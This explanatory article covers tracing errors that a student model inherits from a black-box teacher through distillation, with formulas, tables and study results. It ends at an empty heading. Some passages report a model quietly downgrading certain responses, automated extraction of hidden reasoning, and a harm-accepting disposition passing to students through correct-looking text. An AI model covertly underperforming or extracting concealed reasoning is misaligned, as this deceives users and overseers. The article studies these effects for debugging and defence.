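# Debugging errors inherited from a black-box teacher model, and tracing behaviour to training stages

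## What is distillation from a black-box teacher?

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In testimony to the US Senate judiciary committee, Toner (2026) described it as prompting a model and using its responses as training data for a different model. The teacher is a black box when the student's developer can only send it prompts and read its replies. The developer can't see the teacher's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the probabilities used to pick each word, the data it was trained on or, often, the reasoning that came before the answer.

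Distillation is older than chatbots. According to Techzine, a technology news site, Rich Caruana's team found in 2006 that a small classifier could learn from the labels a larger model had assigned, and in 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the names "teacher" and "student". In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face built DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller than Google's BERT and kept 97% of its performance. They could download BERT and inspect its internals, but a developer who distils from a commercial model today usually reaches it through an API, which takes a prompt and returns text.

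Distillation is widespread. *The distillation panic*, an Interconnects essay by one of the builders of the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, describes Olmo as distilled from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's Nemotron models as distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that companies distill their own models into smaller ones and that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. When a student model gives wrong answers or refuses harmless questions, its developer has to work out whether the fault came from the teacher, the developer's own choice of data, something the student had learned earlier, or a later stage of training.

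### Where a teacher's text enters training

Training usually runs in stages, each with its own data and objective. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with written responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own rollouts (complete sampled responses), and a reward from a test, a checking program or a learned judge determines which of them become more likely. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

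*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recent systems that combine all these kinds of training and sometimes introduce a teacher at a late stage.

Most teacher text enters the student's training data during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, samples a response to each from the teacher, may discard the poor ones, and trains the student on the rest. Pretraining data can also contain such text, because the developer commissioned synthetic documents or because the crawl included web pages written by a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" in the training mix.

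Preference training can carry a teacher's influence even if the teacher wrote none of the training text. OpenAI's statement *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) includes judgements about which answers are better, along with the answers themselves and the reasoning, among the things a second model can learn from. If the teacher acts as judge and favours long, hedged replies, the student will drift towards them, and a developer who searches the SFT responses for the source will not find it there. Even when the data are the source, reading them can fail to reveal it, because a trait can pass through text that has no visible connection with it (subliminal learning).

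### Training on text and training on probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a draw from that distribution gives the next token, $y_t$. The probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens is therefore a product, which Zhao and colleagues take as their starting point:

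$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training adjusts the student's weights, $\theta$, to reduce a loss. Which losses the developer can use depends on what they can see of the teacher.

With access to the teacher's probabilities, $q$, the developer can train the student to match them at every position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. With the most common measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it reads

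$$\mathcal L_{\text{prob}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,y}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}q(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the student gives less probability to tokens that the teacher favours.

With text alone, $q$ is out of sight. The developer has only the tokens that the teacher happened to produce, so the target becomes a distribution with probability 1 on the token in the text and 0 on all others. Every term of the inner sum but one then vanishes, which leaves

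$$\mathcal L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{x,y}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, with the teacher's response in place of a human's. *SODA* (2026), a paper on black-box distillation, treats this loss as the standard baseline and sums it over the response tokens, not the prompt tokens.

Suppose a teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.09 and "Melbourne" 0.01. About one rollout in eleven will name Sydney. If the developer samples once and draws that rollout, the text loss trains the student towards "Sydney", and the data don't show that the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90. The probability loss would have trained the student on all three probabilities. Developers often flatten these probabilities first with a temperature $\tau$ above 1, which divides the teacher's raw scores before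 they become probabilities. At $\tau=2$ the three values become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the student learns more about the less likely answers.

The difference disappears with enough rollouts. When the responses come from the teacher and $\tau$ is 1, the average text loss equals the probability loss plus a constant that does not depend on the student. But developers seldom have more than a few rollouts per prompt. A wrong answer in the training set may be what the teacher nearly always writes or a rare sample, and developers can only find out by sampling the same teacher many more times on the same prompt.

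Matching probabilities also requires a shared tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, because otherwise the two models' probabilities cover different vocabularies. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, notes that the strongest teachers for this work usually provide neither the probabilities nor the tokenizer. It also notes that a teacher's text mixes decisions, such as which element to click, with phrasing and tone. This matters more for inherited faults, because a student trained on the text learns both, even if the developer wanted only the decisions.

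Both losses are usually computed on text that the student did not write. When deployed, however, the student continues its own text, and one unusual token can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training set. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch by having the student write the response $y$ and computing $\mathcal L_{\text{prob}}$ along it, so that the student is corrected in situations it actually encounters.

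That token-by-token comparison is impossible when the teacher returns only text, but researchers have built substitutes. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) requires a substitute to recover guidance from the teacher's text and to evaluate what the current student writes. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, met both requirements with a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's. They used its score as the student's reward and kept training it as the student improved. With OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat as teacher, the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became comparable to it on an automatic evaluation of chat replies. That evaluation measures how highly a grading model rates the replies, not how many of the teacher's factual errors the student inherited. The discriminator is also another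 possible source of errors to check when debugging, since it can reward a habit that the teacher never had.

### What a debugger may have to work with

How far a developer can investigate depends on what they have access to. The table shows what that usually includes when the teacher is a commercial model behind an API.

| Kind of access | Usual position | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | Available | Comparing teacher and student on the same prompt; repeating a prompt to see how often the teacher errs |
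| Teacher's token probabilities | Mostly unavailable | Reading off how strongly the teacher favours an error; probability-based and on-policy distillation |
| Teacher's reasoning | A summary or nothing | Finding the step at which an answer went wrong |
| Teacher's weights | Unavailable | Keeping the same teacher for good; examining its internals |
| Teacher's training data | Unavailable | Following an error back to the documents that taught it |
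| Teacher's past versions | Available until the provider retires them | Putting new prompts to the model that wrote the data |
| Student's checkpoints | Available for stages the developer ran | Finding the stage at which a behaviour first appears |
| Student's training data | Available for stages the developer ran | Searching for examples of the error; retraining without them or with other responses |

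Developers often can't see all of a student's training history, because many projects start from weights that someone else trained. Chi and colleagues trained a Qwen student on GPT-5-Chat responses, but its original maker had already fine-tuned it. Few companies publish the data they use for that earlier fine-tuning, and Nemotron is among the only models with open post-training datasets, according to Interconnects. A developer may therefore have complete records of the last stage and none of the earlier ones, which may include distillation from an undisclosed teacher.

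### What providers withhold or change

Companies that sell access to strong models have reasons to make distillation difficult. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service. The protections that followed also limit what customers with permission to distil can learn about a teacher.

Reasoning is the main thing providers withhold. Current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI hides the exact steps but shows users the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the use of tools. In its internal tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its first set of safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Anthropic's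 *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, developers never receive these models' raw chain of thought. They get an empty field by default and can request a summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that the reasoning reaches API users in encrypted form, and that classifiers look for signs of distillation.

To measure how much a student gains from seeing a teacher's exact reasoning, OpenAI trained some copies of a pretrained model on that reasoning and others on what users normally see. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that after SFT, the students trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* explains that after further training, this advantage held only at the largest compute budget tested, and at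 smaller budgets the other students were ahead. Having only a summary of the reasoning also makes debugging harder, because the summary may omit the faulty step or contain a mistake that the reasoning did not.

Providers may also route a request to a different model from the one requested. According to Anthropic, a suspected distillation attempt is one of the triggers for Fable 5's classifiers. In the apps, the request then goes to the latest Claude Opus model, with a notice to the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers can opt in to a fallback model, in which case the response object records the switch. A dataset collected with the fallback turned on can contain outputs from two teachers labelled as one, unless the developer kept that record.

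Anthropic briefly used a hidden measure for a different purpose. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 would quietly downgrade its responses to requests about cutting-edge AI development. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog. It applied the hidden measure to work such as building pretraining pipelines, while visible safeguards covered distillation attempts. By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had replaced the hidden measure with the visible fallback.

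Altering the text itself is technically possible. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to sample a teacher's reasoning so that students learn less from it while the teacher stays as accurate. On the MATH and GSM8K mathematics problems, students trained on this text did significantly worse than students trained on ordinary samples from an equally accurate teacher. The paper is a research demonstration and doesn't describe any company's service. If a provider adopted the method, a student could pick up faults from the teacher's text that the teacher doesn't show in its own answers.

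### What "caused by" means

A statement that the teacher caused a student's error is a claim about a training run that did not take place: had the training differed in some stated way, the student would have behaved differently. Let $A$ be the training as it happened, $A'$ the same training with one thing changed, and $B$ the behaviour. The effect of the change is

$$\Delta=\Pr(B\mid A)-\Pr(B\mid A').$$

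Each probability is a rate over prompts and rollouts, and ideally over several training runs, because two runs on identical data can produce somewhat different students. Resemblance alone does not meet this standard. Teacher and student may give the same wrong date because the same web page was in their pretraining data, in which case different teacher responses might not have changed the student's answer.

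The size of an effect depends on what the developer compares against. If 12% of a student's responses use a faulty method, and the rate falls to 4% when the developer keeps the prompts but replaces the teacher's responses with another model's, then the original teacher's responses account for eight percentage points relative to that other model. A third model's responses might give a different figure. To test the choice of prompts, the developer would keep the teacher and change the prompts. To test the student's earlier training, they would train a different base model on the same SFT data, and to test a later stage, they would train the student without it.

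The resulting shares need not add up to 100%. A fault may require both a teacher that makes a mistake and a base model already prone to it, so changing either one removes the fault and each is counted as its full cause. Or the teacher's responses and the pretraining data may each be enough to produce the fault alone. Then $\Delta$ is zero when only one is changed, and only a run that changes both will show an effect.

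## Which of a teacher's errors does a student learn?

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly makes all of the teacher's errors. Real students imitate imperfectly, and whether that helps or hurts depends on the direction in which they miss. Take a question with a numerical answer, and write $t_0$ for the truth, $t$ for the teacher's answer and $s$ for the student's. Since $s-t_0=(s-t)+(t-t_0)$, squaring gives

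$$(s-t_0)^2=(s-t)^2+(t-t_0)^2+2(s-t)(t-t_0).$$

Suppose the teacher's answer is 0.3 too high and the student's is another 0.1 above it. The three terms are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.06, so the student's true squared error is 0.16. Perfect imitation would reduce $s-t$ to zero but leave a squared error of 0.09. If the student's answer were instead 0.1 below the teacher's, the last term would be −0.06 and the squared error would be 0.04. This is lower than the teacher's 0.09, so imitating the teacher more closely would make the student worse.

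Distillation reduces only the mismatch between $s$ and $t$. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, worked out what happens when the truth depends on something that the teacher cannot represent. Their truth, teacher and student are all small two-layer networks, not language models. The true network responds to a hidden factor of strength $\delta$, which the teacher lacks. They track two average errors and the gap between them:

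$$E_{ts}=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(t-s)^2],\qquad E_{t_0s}=\tfrac12\mathbb E[(t_0-s)^2],\qquad \Delta=E_{t_0s}-E_{ts}.$$

They prove that $\delta$ has no effect on the imitation error $E_{ts}$ at any point in training, while the true error $E_{t_0s}$ rises steadily with $\delta$. The proof relies on the fact that the training signal, $t-s$, never contains the missing factor. When the true network had 12 hidden units, the gap between the two errors grew from zero to about 0.27 as $\delta$ went from 0 to 0.15, and the imitation error did not change. A larger student barely changed the gap. The imitation error can therefore keep falling during training while the true error levels off at a value determined by the teacher's omission.

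This gives a rough test for where a fault comes from. Low imitation error with high true error suggests the teacher is at fault, while high imitation error suggests the student is too small. But the test requires correct answers from a source other than the teacher, and these may be scarce, since a developer with plenty of them might not have needed the teacher.

Hara and Hino contrast their result with older work on teachers whose errors are random. A student can become more accurate than a noisy teacher because random errors average out over many examples, whereas an omission is the same in every example. Language models make both kinds of error. If a teacher answers "Canberra" in 90% of rollouts and "Sydney" in 9%, a student trained on enough of them will have "Canberra" as its most probable answer, but will still sometimes answer "Sydney" when sampled.

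### Errors that the teacher makes only sometimes

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted occasional errors of this kind in teachers and measured how many reached the students. The task was to score eight items, such as products matching a shopping query, and return a list with one entry per item. They fine-tuned each teacher on lists after dropping each list's last entry with probability 0.2. The teachers ended the list one item early in 19–22% of sampled responses, but not under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Before distillation, the students made the error in at most one of 808 samples.

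The experiment compared two ways of matching the teacher's probabilities. One is the probability loss of the previous section, also called the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each token $v$ by the teacher's probability, $q(v)$. The other, reverse KL, swaps the two models and weights each token by the student's own probability, $p(v)$:

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

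A token that the student almost never writes adds next to nothing to this sum, however often the teacher writes it.

Li and colleagues turn this into a speed. Now let $p$ and $q$ be the student's and the teacher's probabilities of closing the list early, let $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the student's log-odds, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Each visit to the decision moves $z$ by about

$$\text{forward: }2\eta\,(q-p),\qquad \text{reverse: }2\eta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

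For a teacher at $q=0.2$ and a student at $p=0.0007$, these come to $0.4\eta$ and $0.008\eta$, so the forward KL update is about fifty times larger. Both updates reach zero at $p=q$. On this account, a student trained with reverse KL would also reach the teacher's error rate, but much later.

In both arms, the student wrote the lists and the teacher supervised, for 42 training steps. A third group of students trained on lists the teacher wrote. The table shows how much the students' error rate rose, in percentage points.

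| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Training on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B from Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B from 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B from 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
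| Olmo-3-7B from Olmo-3.1-32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The same split between forward and reverse KL appeared with a repeated item ID, with two errors in database queries, and with teachers that made the list error in as few as 2% or as many as 78% of samples. To test the explanation, Li and colleagues took the one position where the error happens and raised the reverse-KL update there to the size that forward KL would have used. They did not change the update's direction or any other position. The error then appeared in about a fifth of the Qwen3 students' samples and a quarter of the Llama students'. This is good evidence that reverse KL's small update at that position was keeping students from learning the error.

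The protection has limits. Over 210 steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 runs acquired the error at nearly the teacher's full rate, while the other five stayed at or close to zero. Students that already made the error were far more vulnerable. Training with reverse KL for 42 steps raised the rate of early closing by about one percentage point in a Qwen3 student that started at 0.05% of samples, and by 11.7 points in one that started at 0.11%. In a separate mathematics run, with an update budget about 57 times as large, students picked up most of the teacher's characteristic phrases, whether or not they had produced them before. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claim of a delay to planted errors at single decisions and do not extend it to a teacher's natural habits.

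### What carries over when the teacher gives only text

A developer with a black-box teacher can't compute either divergence, so they mostly can't get the delay that reverse KL provides. The last column of the table applies to them. Students trained on the teacher's text made the planted error about as often as the teacher did. They trained for 71 steps, longer than the on-policy students, but the extra steps don't explain the difference. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the clean Qwen3 student on the teacher's samples for 42 steps, with the same prompts, batch size and learning rate as reverse KL, the error rose by 10.1 points. At ten times that learning rate, it rose by 18.7.

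A developer who tests a student only with greedy decoding can miss an error that users meet in one response out of five. Qwen3 students that had acquired the error through forward KL still produced almost perfect lists under greedy decoding, and the error showed up only in sampled responses. Greedy decoding did reveal some damage in the Olmo and Llama students. As a precaution, a developer could train the student on the teacher's greedy outputs instead of random samples. These teachers' greedy outputs were valid, so the training data would have contained few early closings, if any. This would not help with an error that the teacher makes most of the time.

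Black-box substitutes for on-policy distillation, such as the discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, also reward text that the student has written, so an error that the student almost never makes would rarely be rewarded. A similar delay seems likely, but *ErrOPD* did not test it.

An inherited error may also look different in the student. One teacher sometimes added a fixed explanatory sentence after a database query. Students trained with forward KL learned to keep writing after the query, but none of their 1,444 erroneous samples contained the teacher's sentence. In another test, they learned to give item IDs that weren't on the list of real ones, but didn't learn the false ID that the teacher used. In both tests, forward KL taught the students to begin the error but not to continue it as the teacher did. Training on the teacher's full text includes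 those later tokens, which makes an exact copy more likely. Even so, searching the teacher's outputs for the student's exact wording could miss the source.

### A disposition carried by correct answers

Anyone who counted the items could see the planted errors in the training text. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studies a teacher whose training text contains no mistake of the relevant kind. Starting from 22 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between an operational goal and avoiding harm to people, they trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept the harm and another to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test of such choices, the harm-accepting copy avoided harm in 25% of cases and the harm-avoiding copy in 56%, compared with 51% for the original model. The two copies' scores on science questions and rates of complying with harmful requests did not change significantly.

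Both copies and the original then answered ordinary science and engineering questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only correct responses, and only to questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, so the training sets differed only in which teacher had written them. No set contained a harmful request or a refusal. Tang and Yen fine-tuned students from other model families on each set. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The figures for Granite-4.1-8B were 52% and 28%. Students of the unmodified teacher avoided harm in about 45% of cases.

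Part of this effect is a shift in a trade-off, since students of the harm-avoiding teacher also held back more often when only property was at stake. The effect also varied across teachers. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, Ministral-8B showed the same ordering with smaller differences, and Granite-4.1-8B showed hardly any difference.

To find what carried the disposition, they ran both modified teachers over the same text and marked the positions where the two predicted different next words. These were about 2% of positions and included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss cut the difference between the two Granite students from 23 percentage points to 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not help. A developer can't use this method with a closed teacher, because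 it requires the teacher's next-word prediction at every position and a second version of the teacher for comparison. Rewriting the responses with another model needs only text, but a significant difference remained in all nine combinations of rewriter and student they tried.

Later training hides part of the effect. Preference optimisation on safety data raised harm avoidance in Granite students of both the unmodified and the harm-accepting teacher, and narrowed the gap between the two groups of students from 17 points to 7. For Qwen students, the gap narrowed only from 15 points to 13. A developer who saw only the overall rise might conclude that preference optimisation had removed the inherited disposition.

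Reverse KL held back the planted list error but still passed this disposition on. When the teacher only scored text the students had written, Granite students ended at 33% or 43% harm avoidance, depending on the teacher. The list experiments suggest a reason. Students hardly ever closed a list early, but they already chose the harmful option in a large share of scenarios, so reverse KL had many such choices to reinforce.

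### A case where refusals did not pass

A student can also fail to pick up a teacher's trait. The best-known worry about Chinese teachers is that their students will inherit censorship, and in one test this did not happen. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model that avoids or softens subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. They work for CTGT, which has an interest in the result because the page reporting it also promotes the company's own finance models. However, they published the prompts, evaluation code and models, so others can check the result.

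Their test pairs each sensitive question about China with a similar one about another country. Asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the teacher cited bad weather and mismanagement and gave no death toll. Asked about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin, forced collectivisation and three to five million dead. Four judge models from different American companies scored the responses for censorship from 0 to 100. On 76 pairs about politics, the teacher scored 45.45 points higher on the questions about China than on their partners. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.43 points higher on them before training on DeepSeek's outputs and 1.39 points lower afterwards, which Yu and colleagues report as no significant change. On a wider set that added economic events, the teacher's difference was 32 points, and those of the untrained and trained GPT-OSS models were all between 2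 and 4.

This does not contradict *Imprinting*, because the two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Tang and Yen altered a general tendency, which may affect word choice in any response, whereas DeepSeek's censorship depends on the subject, and the finance questions were mostly far from the censored subjects. Their students were also much smaller, and already split between the two options. GPT-OSS-120B showed little censorship to begin with, and behaviours that a student almost never showed spread slowly under reverse KL, though CTGT's students trained on text. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The CTGT result is decent evidence that narrow training data from a censored teacher need not produce a censored student. It doesn't show what would happen if the prompts had included Chinese politics, or whether DeepSeek passed on a trait that the test did not measure.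 Research on subliminal learning has shown that a trait can transfer even when the prompts have no visible connection to it.

### Errors that are not copies

Some of a student's faults come from gaps in the teacher's data. Developers often run the teacher on many tasks, check the results automatically and keep only the successes. *PROOF-Gen* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), a study from Apple, examined how this filtering affects a dataset for customer-service agents. The teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 158 of 2,171 telecom tasks. In a smaller analysis of three kinds of service, it made more than half of the required tool calls correctly in two-thirds of its failed attempts. It typically missed a single step, such as switching on roaming for a customer who was abroad, and the filter then discarded the whole attempt. The remaining data contained many examples of routine steps and very few of the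 difficult ones.

Students trained on the successes alone got better at individual steps, by 25 percentage points on one measure, but completed no more tasks in any of the four combinations of student and benchmark. Ta and colleagues then had a stronger model read each failure and write advice for the teacher, which tried the task again with the advice in its prompt. The teacher completed 279 of the 300 telecom tasks it retried after failing. They added these successful attempts to the training set, with the advice removed. The task score of a Qwen3-4B student rose from 0.132 before fine-tuning to 0.529, above the unaided teacher's 0.205.

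Part of that gain comes from having more data (437 attempts instead of 158) and from the skill of the stronger model behind the advice, rather than from filling the gap. No example in the smaller set teaches the student to forget the roaming setting, so a search for bad examples would find nothing to delete. The student had this weakness before distillation, and the teacher's data did not fix it.

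A student may also fail because the teacher's reasoning, though correct, is too hard for it. It can learn the first steps of a long derivation without being able to carry out the crucial one, and a mistake there invalidates everything after it. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) describes a way to select training solutions that accounts for this. The method first samples the student several times on each problem and computes two numbers: the share of answers that are wrong, and the share of those wrong answers that agree on the most common one. If seven out of ten answers are wrong and six of those seven are identical, the values are 0.70 and 0.86. The paper classes this as a "stubborn" error, which suggests a fixed misconception. Seven different wrong answers would suggest that the student has no stable method.

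The teacher then writes several corrections of a failed attempt. For each correction $c$ that ends in the right answer, Zhu and colleagues compute how readily the student could have written its beginning:

$$\text{score}(c)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i=1}^{|W|}\log p_\theta(c_i\mid x,h,c_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $h$ is the correct part of the student's own attempt, and $W$ covers the first eight sentences after the attempt went wrong. They keep the correction with the highest score. Later sentences don't count, because the student can follow them more easily once it has made the difficult turn. The score uses only the student's probabilities, so it works with a black-box teacher. Students trained this way had the highest average accuracy among the methods compared, over five mathematics benchmarks and for two different base models. That supports the selection method as a whole. It does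 not prove that any particular failure came from reasoning out of the student's reach.

On-policy distillation addresses the same problem by training on text that the student can already write, but this can introduce another kind of error because the teacher has to continue from the student's mistakes. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this with a Qwen3-4B teacher on 85 problems that the teacher could usually solve and the student had got wrong. The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch. When it continued from seven-eighths of the way through the student's faulty solution, it was right 29% of the time, and in 35% of cases it reached the student's wrong answer. When it continued from solutions that the student had got right, its accuracy stayed at 93% or above, so length alone does not explain the drop.

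The teacher could still recognise the mistakes. When the researchers asked it to list errors in the student's text, between 73% and 81% of those it listed were genuine, even at points from which it rarely reached the right answer. The student is then learning from a teacher that repeats the student's own error. A developer who sees both models give the same wrong answer could easily blame the teacher, although the teacher alone would usually have answered correctly. The experiment revealed the problem using only the teacher's written continuations, so a black-box teacher that completes a student's half-finished solutions may well repeat the student's errors too.

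### Right answers with faulty reasoning

The usual safeguard in all this work is to check the final answer, which is automatic and takes little compute but tests only the last line. A solution that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes arrives at 1/4 and passes. SFT then trains the student on every token of the response, including the wrong step. A student that learned this method would simplify 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2.

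How much faulty reasoning gets through depends on the difficulty of the questions. Suppose that a share $a$ of the teacher's rollouts reason soundly and always reach the right answer, and that the rest reach it by luck with probability $g$. Among the rollouts that pass the check, the share with faulty reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,g}{a+(1-a)\,g}.$$

On multiple-choice questions with four options, $g$ is about 0.25. If the teacher reasons soundly 90% of the time, fewer than 3% of the kept rollouts are faulty. On hard questions where it reasons soundly only 20% of the time, half of the kept rollouts are faulty. Sampling the teacher repeatedly until it gets an answer right adds more of these hard questions to the training set but doesn't lower the share of their kept rollouts that are faulty.

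Experimental evidence on this point is indirect. The study of teachers that follow a student's mistakes also tested a remedy, in which the teacher critiques the failed solution and the student rewrites the solution from its last error, with the critique and the correct answer in view. This raised a Qwen3-1.7B student's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 50.1% to 54.7%. When the student saw the correct answer but no critique, its average was 5.9 points lower than with both, which is worse than ordinary on-policy distillation. The likely cause, according to the study, is that the student could now reach the given answer without correcting its derivation, and so learned to state answers instead of working them out. The study did not check the derivations to confirm this. The comparison rests on a single training run, although the drop is far larger than the variation of about half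 a point seen between runs.

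## Why is the source of an inherited error hard to find?

Suppose a developer distils a student model from a commercial teacher and notices some weeks later that the student adds percentages it should compound. When a price rises by 10% and then by 20%, the student gives the total rise as 30%. The correct figure is 32%, because the second rise applies to the higher price ($1.10\times1.20=1.32$). This error could have arisen in at least six different ways.

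| Possible cause | How it could make the student add percentages |
|---|---|
| Copied teacher error | The teacher added percentages in its responses |
| Choice of prompts or filter | The prompts involved only small rises and rounded answers, so that adding looked right; or the filter favoured short responses that skip the multiplication |
| The student's pretraining | The student had already picked up the shortcut from web pages |
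| A student too weak for the teacher's method | The teacher compounded correctly, but the student could not follow the steps and fell back on adding |
| A later training stage | Reinforcement learning rewarded brief answers, and the shortcut is brief |
| The service around the teacher | A hidden system prompt asked for quick estimates, the provider silently updated the model, the sampling settings changed, or a shortened version of the reasoning left out the multiplication |

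Fixing an inherited error requires a better teacher or a different training target if the teacher is wrong, but a larger student if the student has too little capacity. Hara and Hino point out that the distillation loss alone does not show which is needed.

When an error comes from the student's own weakness, the cause is easy to overlook because the teacher's text contains no mistake. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. They did better after training on shorter, simpler reasoning. Researchers call this mismatch between student and teacher a capacity gap. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) attributes the gap partly to differences in reasoning style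 as well as size, and notes that earlier work had not examined how much it matters under realistic conditions.

Developers have the least control over the service around the teacher. They query a model together with its system prompt, settings and the software that runs it, and the provider can change any of these without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's coding tool in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. It later tested the prompt line by line and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. None of these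 changes affected the API, but anyone who gathered training examples through Claude Code in those weeks may have used a weaker teacher.

### Control tests in order of cost

Four tests can rule out many of these causes. Each measures how often the fault appears on one fixed set of questions.

The cheapest check is to ask the teacher the questions, using the prompt format and settings that produced the training data. This costs only API fees, but a rare error takes many samples to find. If the teacher makes an error with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-q)^n$. In Li and colleagues' *ErrOPD* experiments, one teacher made the planted list error in 18 of 800 samples, or 2.25%. At that rate, 25 samples would miss the error 57% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require 132 samples.

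Testing the student as it was before distillation requires a saved copy of the starting weights and some computing time. A high fault rate suggests that the fault came from earlier training, but a low rate is less conclusive. In another *ErrOPD* experiment, the teacher wrote a particular false product ID in 148 of 800 samples, and the student wrote it in none before distillation. The student's true rate could still have been as high as about 0.4%, and a lower rate than that was enough to leave one student vulnerable to the list error. If the starting point is a base model, it may fail to answer in a usable form, so a low fault rate would mean little.

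If the student was trained further after distillation, the developer can test the checkpoint from the end of each stage to see when the fault appeared. Checkpoints from the middle of a stage can be misleading. When Li and colleagues trained students with forward KL on a teacher that cut its lists short in 48% of samples, the students made the error in 76% of samples at step 28 and in 25% at step 42. A fault that first appears after a late stage may still depend on something the student learned earlier.

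The most expensive test is to retrain the student from the same starting weights on another teacher's responses to the same prompts. It is the only one of the four that changes a suspected cause and measures the effect. If the developer filters each teacher's responses separately, different prompts survive, so the new run changes the prompts as well as the teacher. The developer can avoid this by keeping only the prompts for which both teachers' responses passed the filter. Retraining on the original responses with a different random seed shows how much the fault rate varies by chance.

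Test conditions also have to match, including the date in the system prompt. Many open-weight models come with a template that inserts today's date there. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six models on four benchmarks, changing only that date. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, and moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. A fault rate measured over many questions should therefore stay fairly stable from one day to the next, but a comparison of which questions each model gets wrong may change.

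### A worked example with invented numbers

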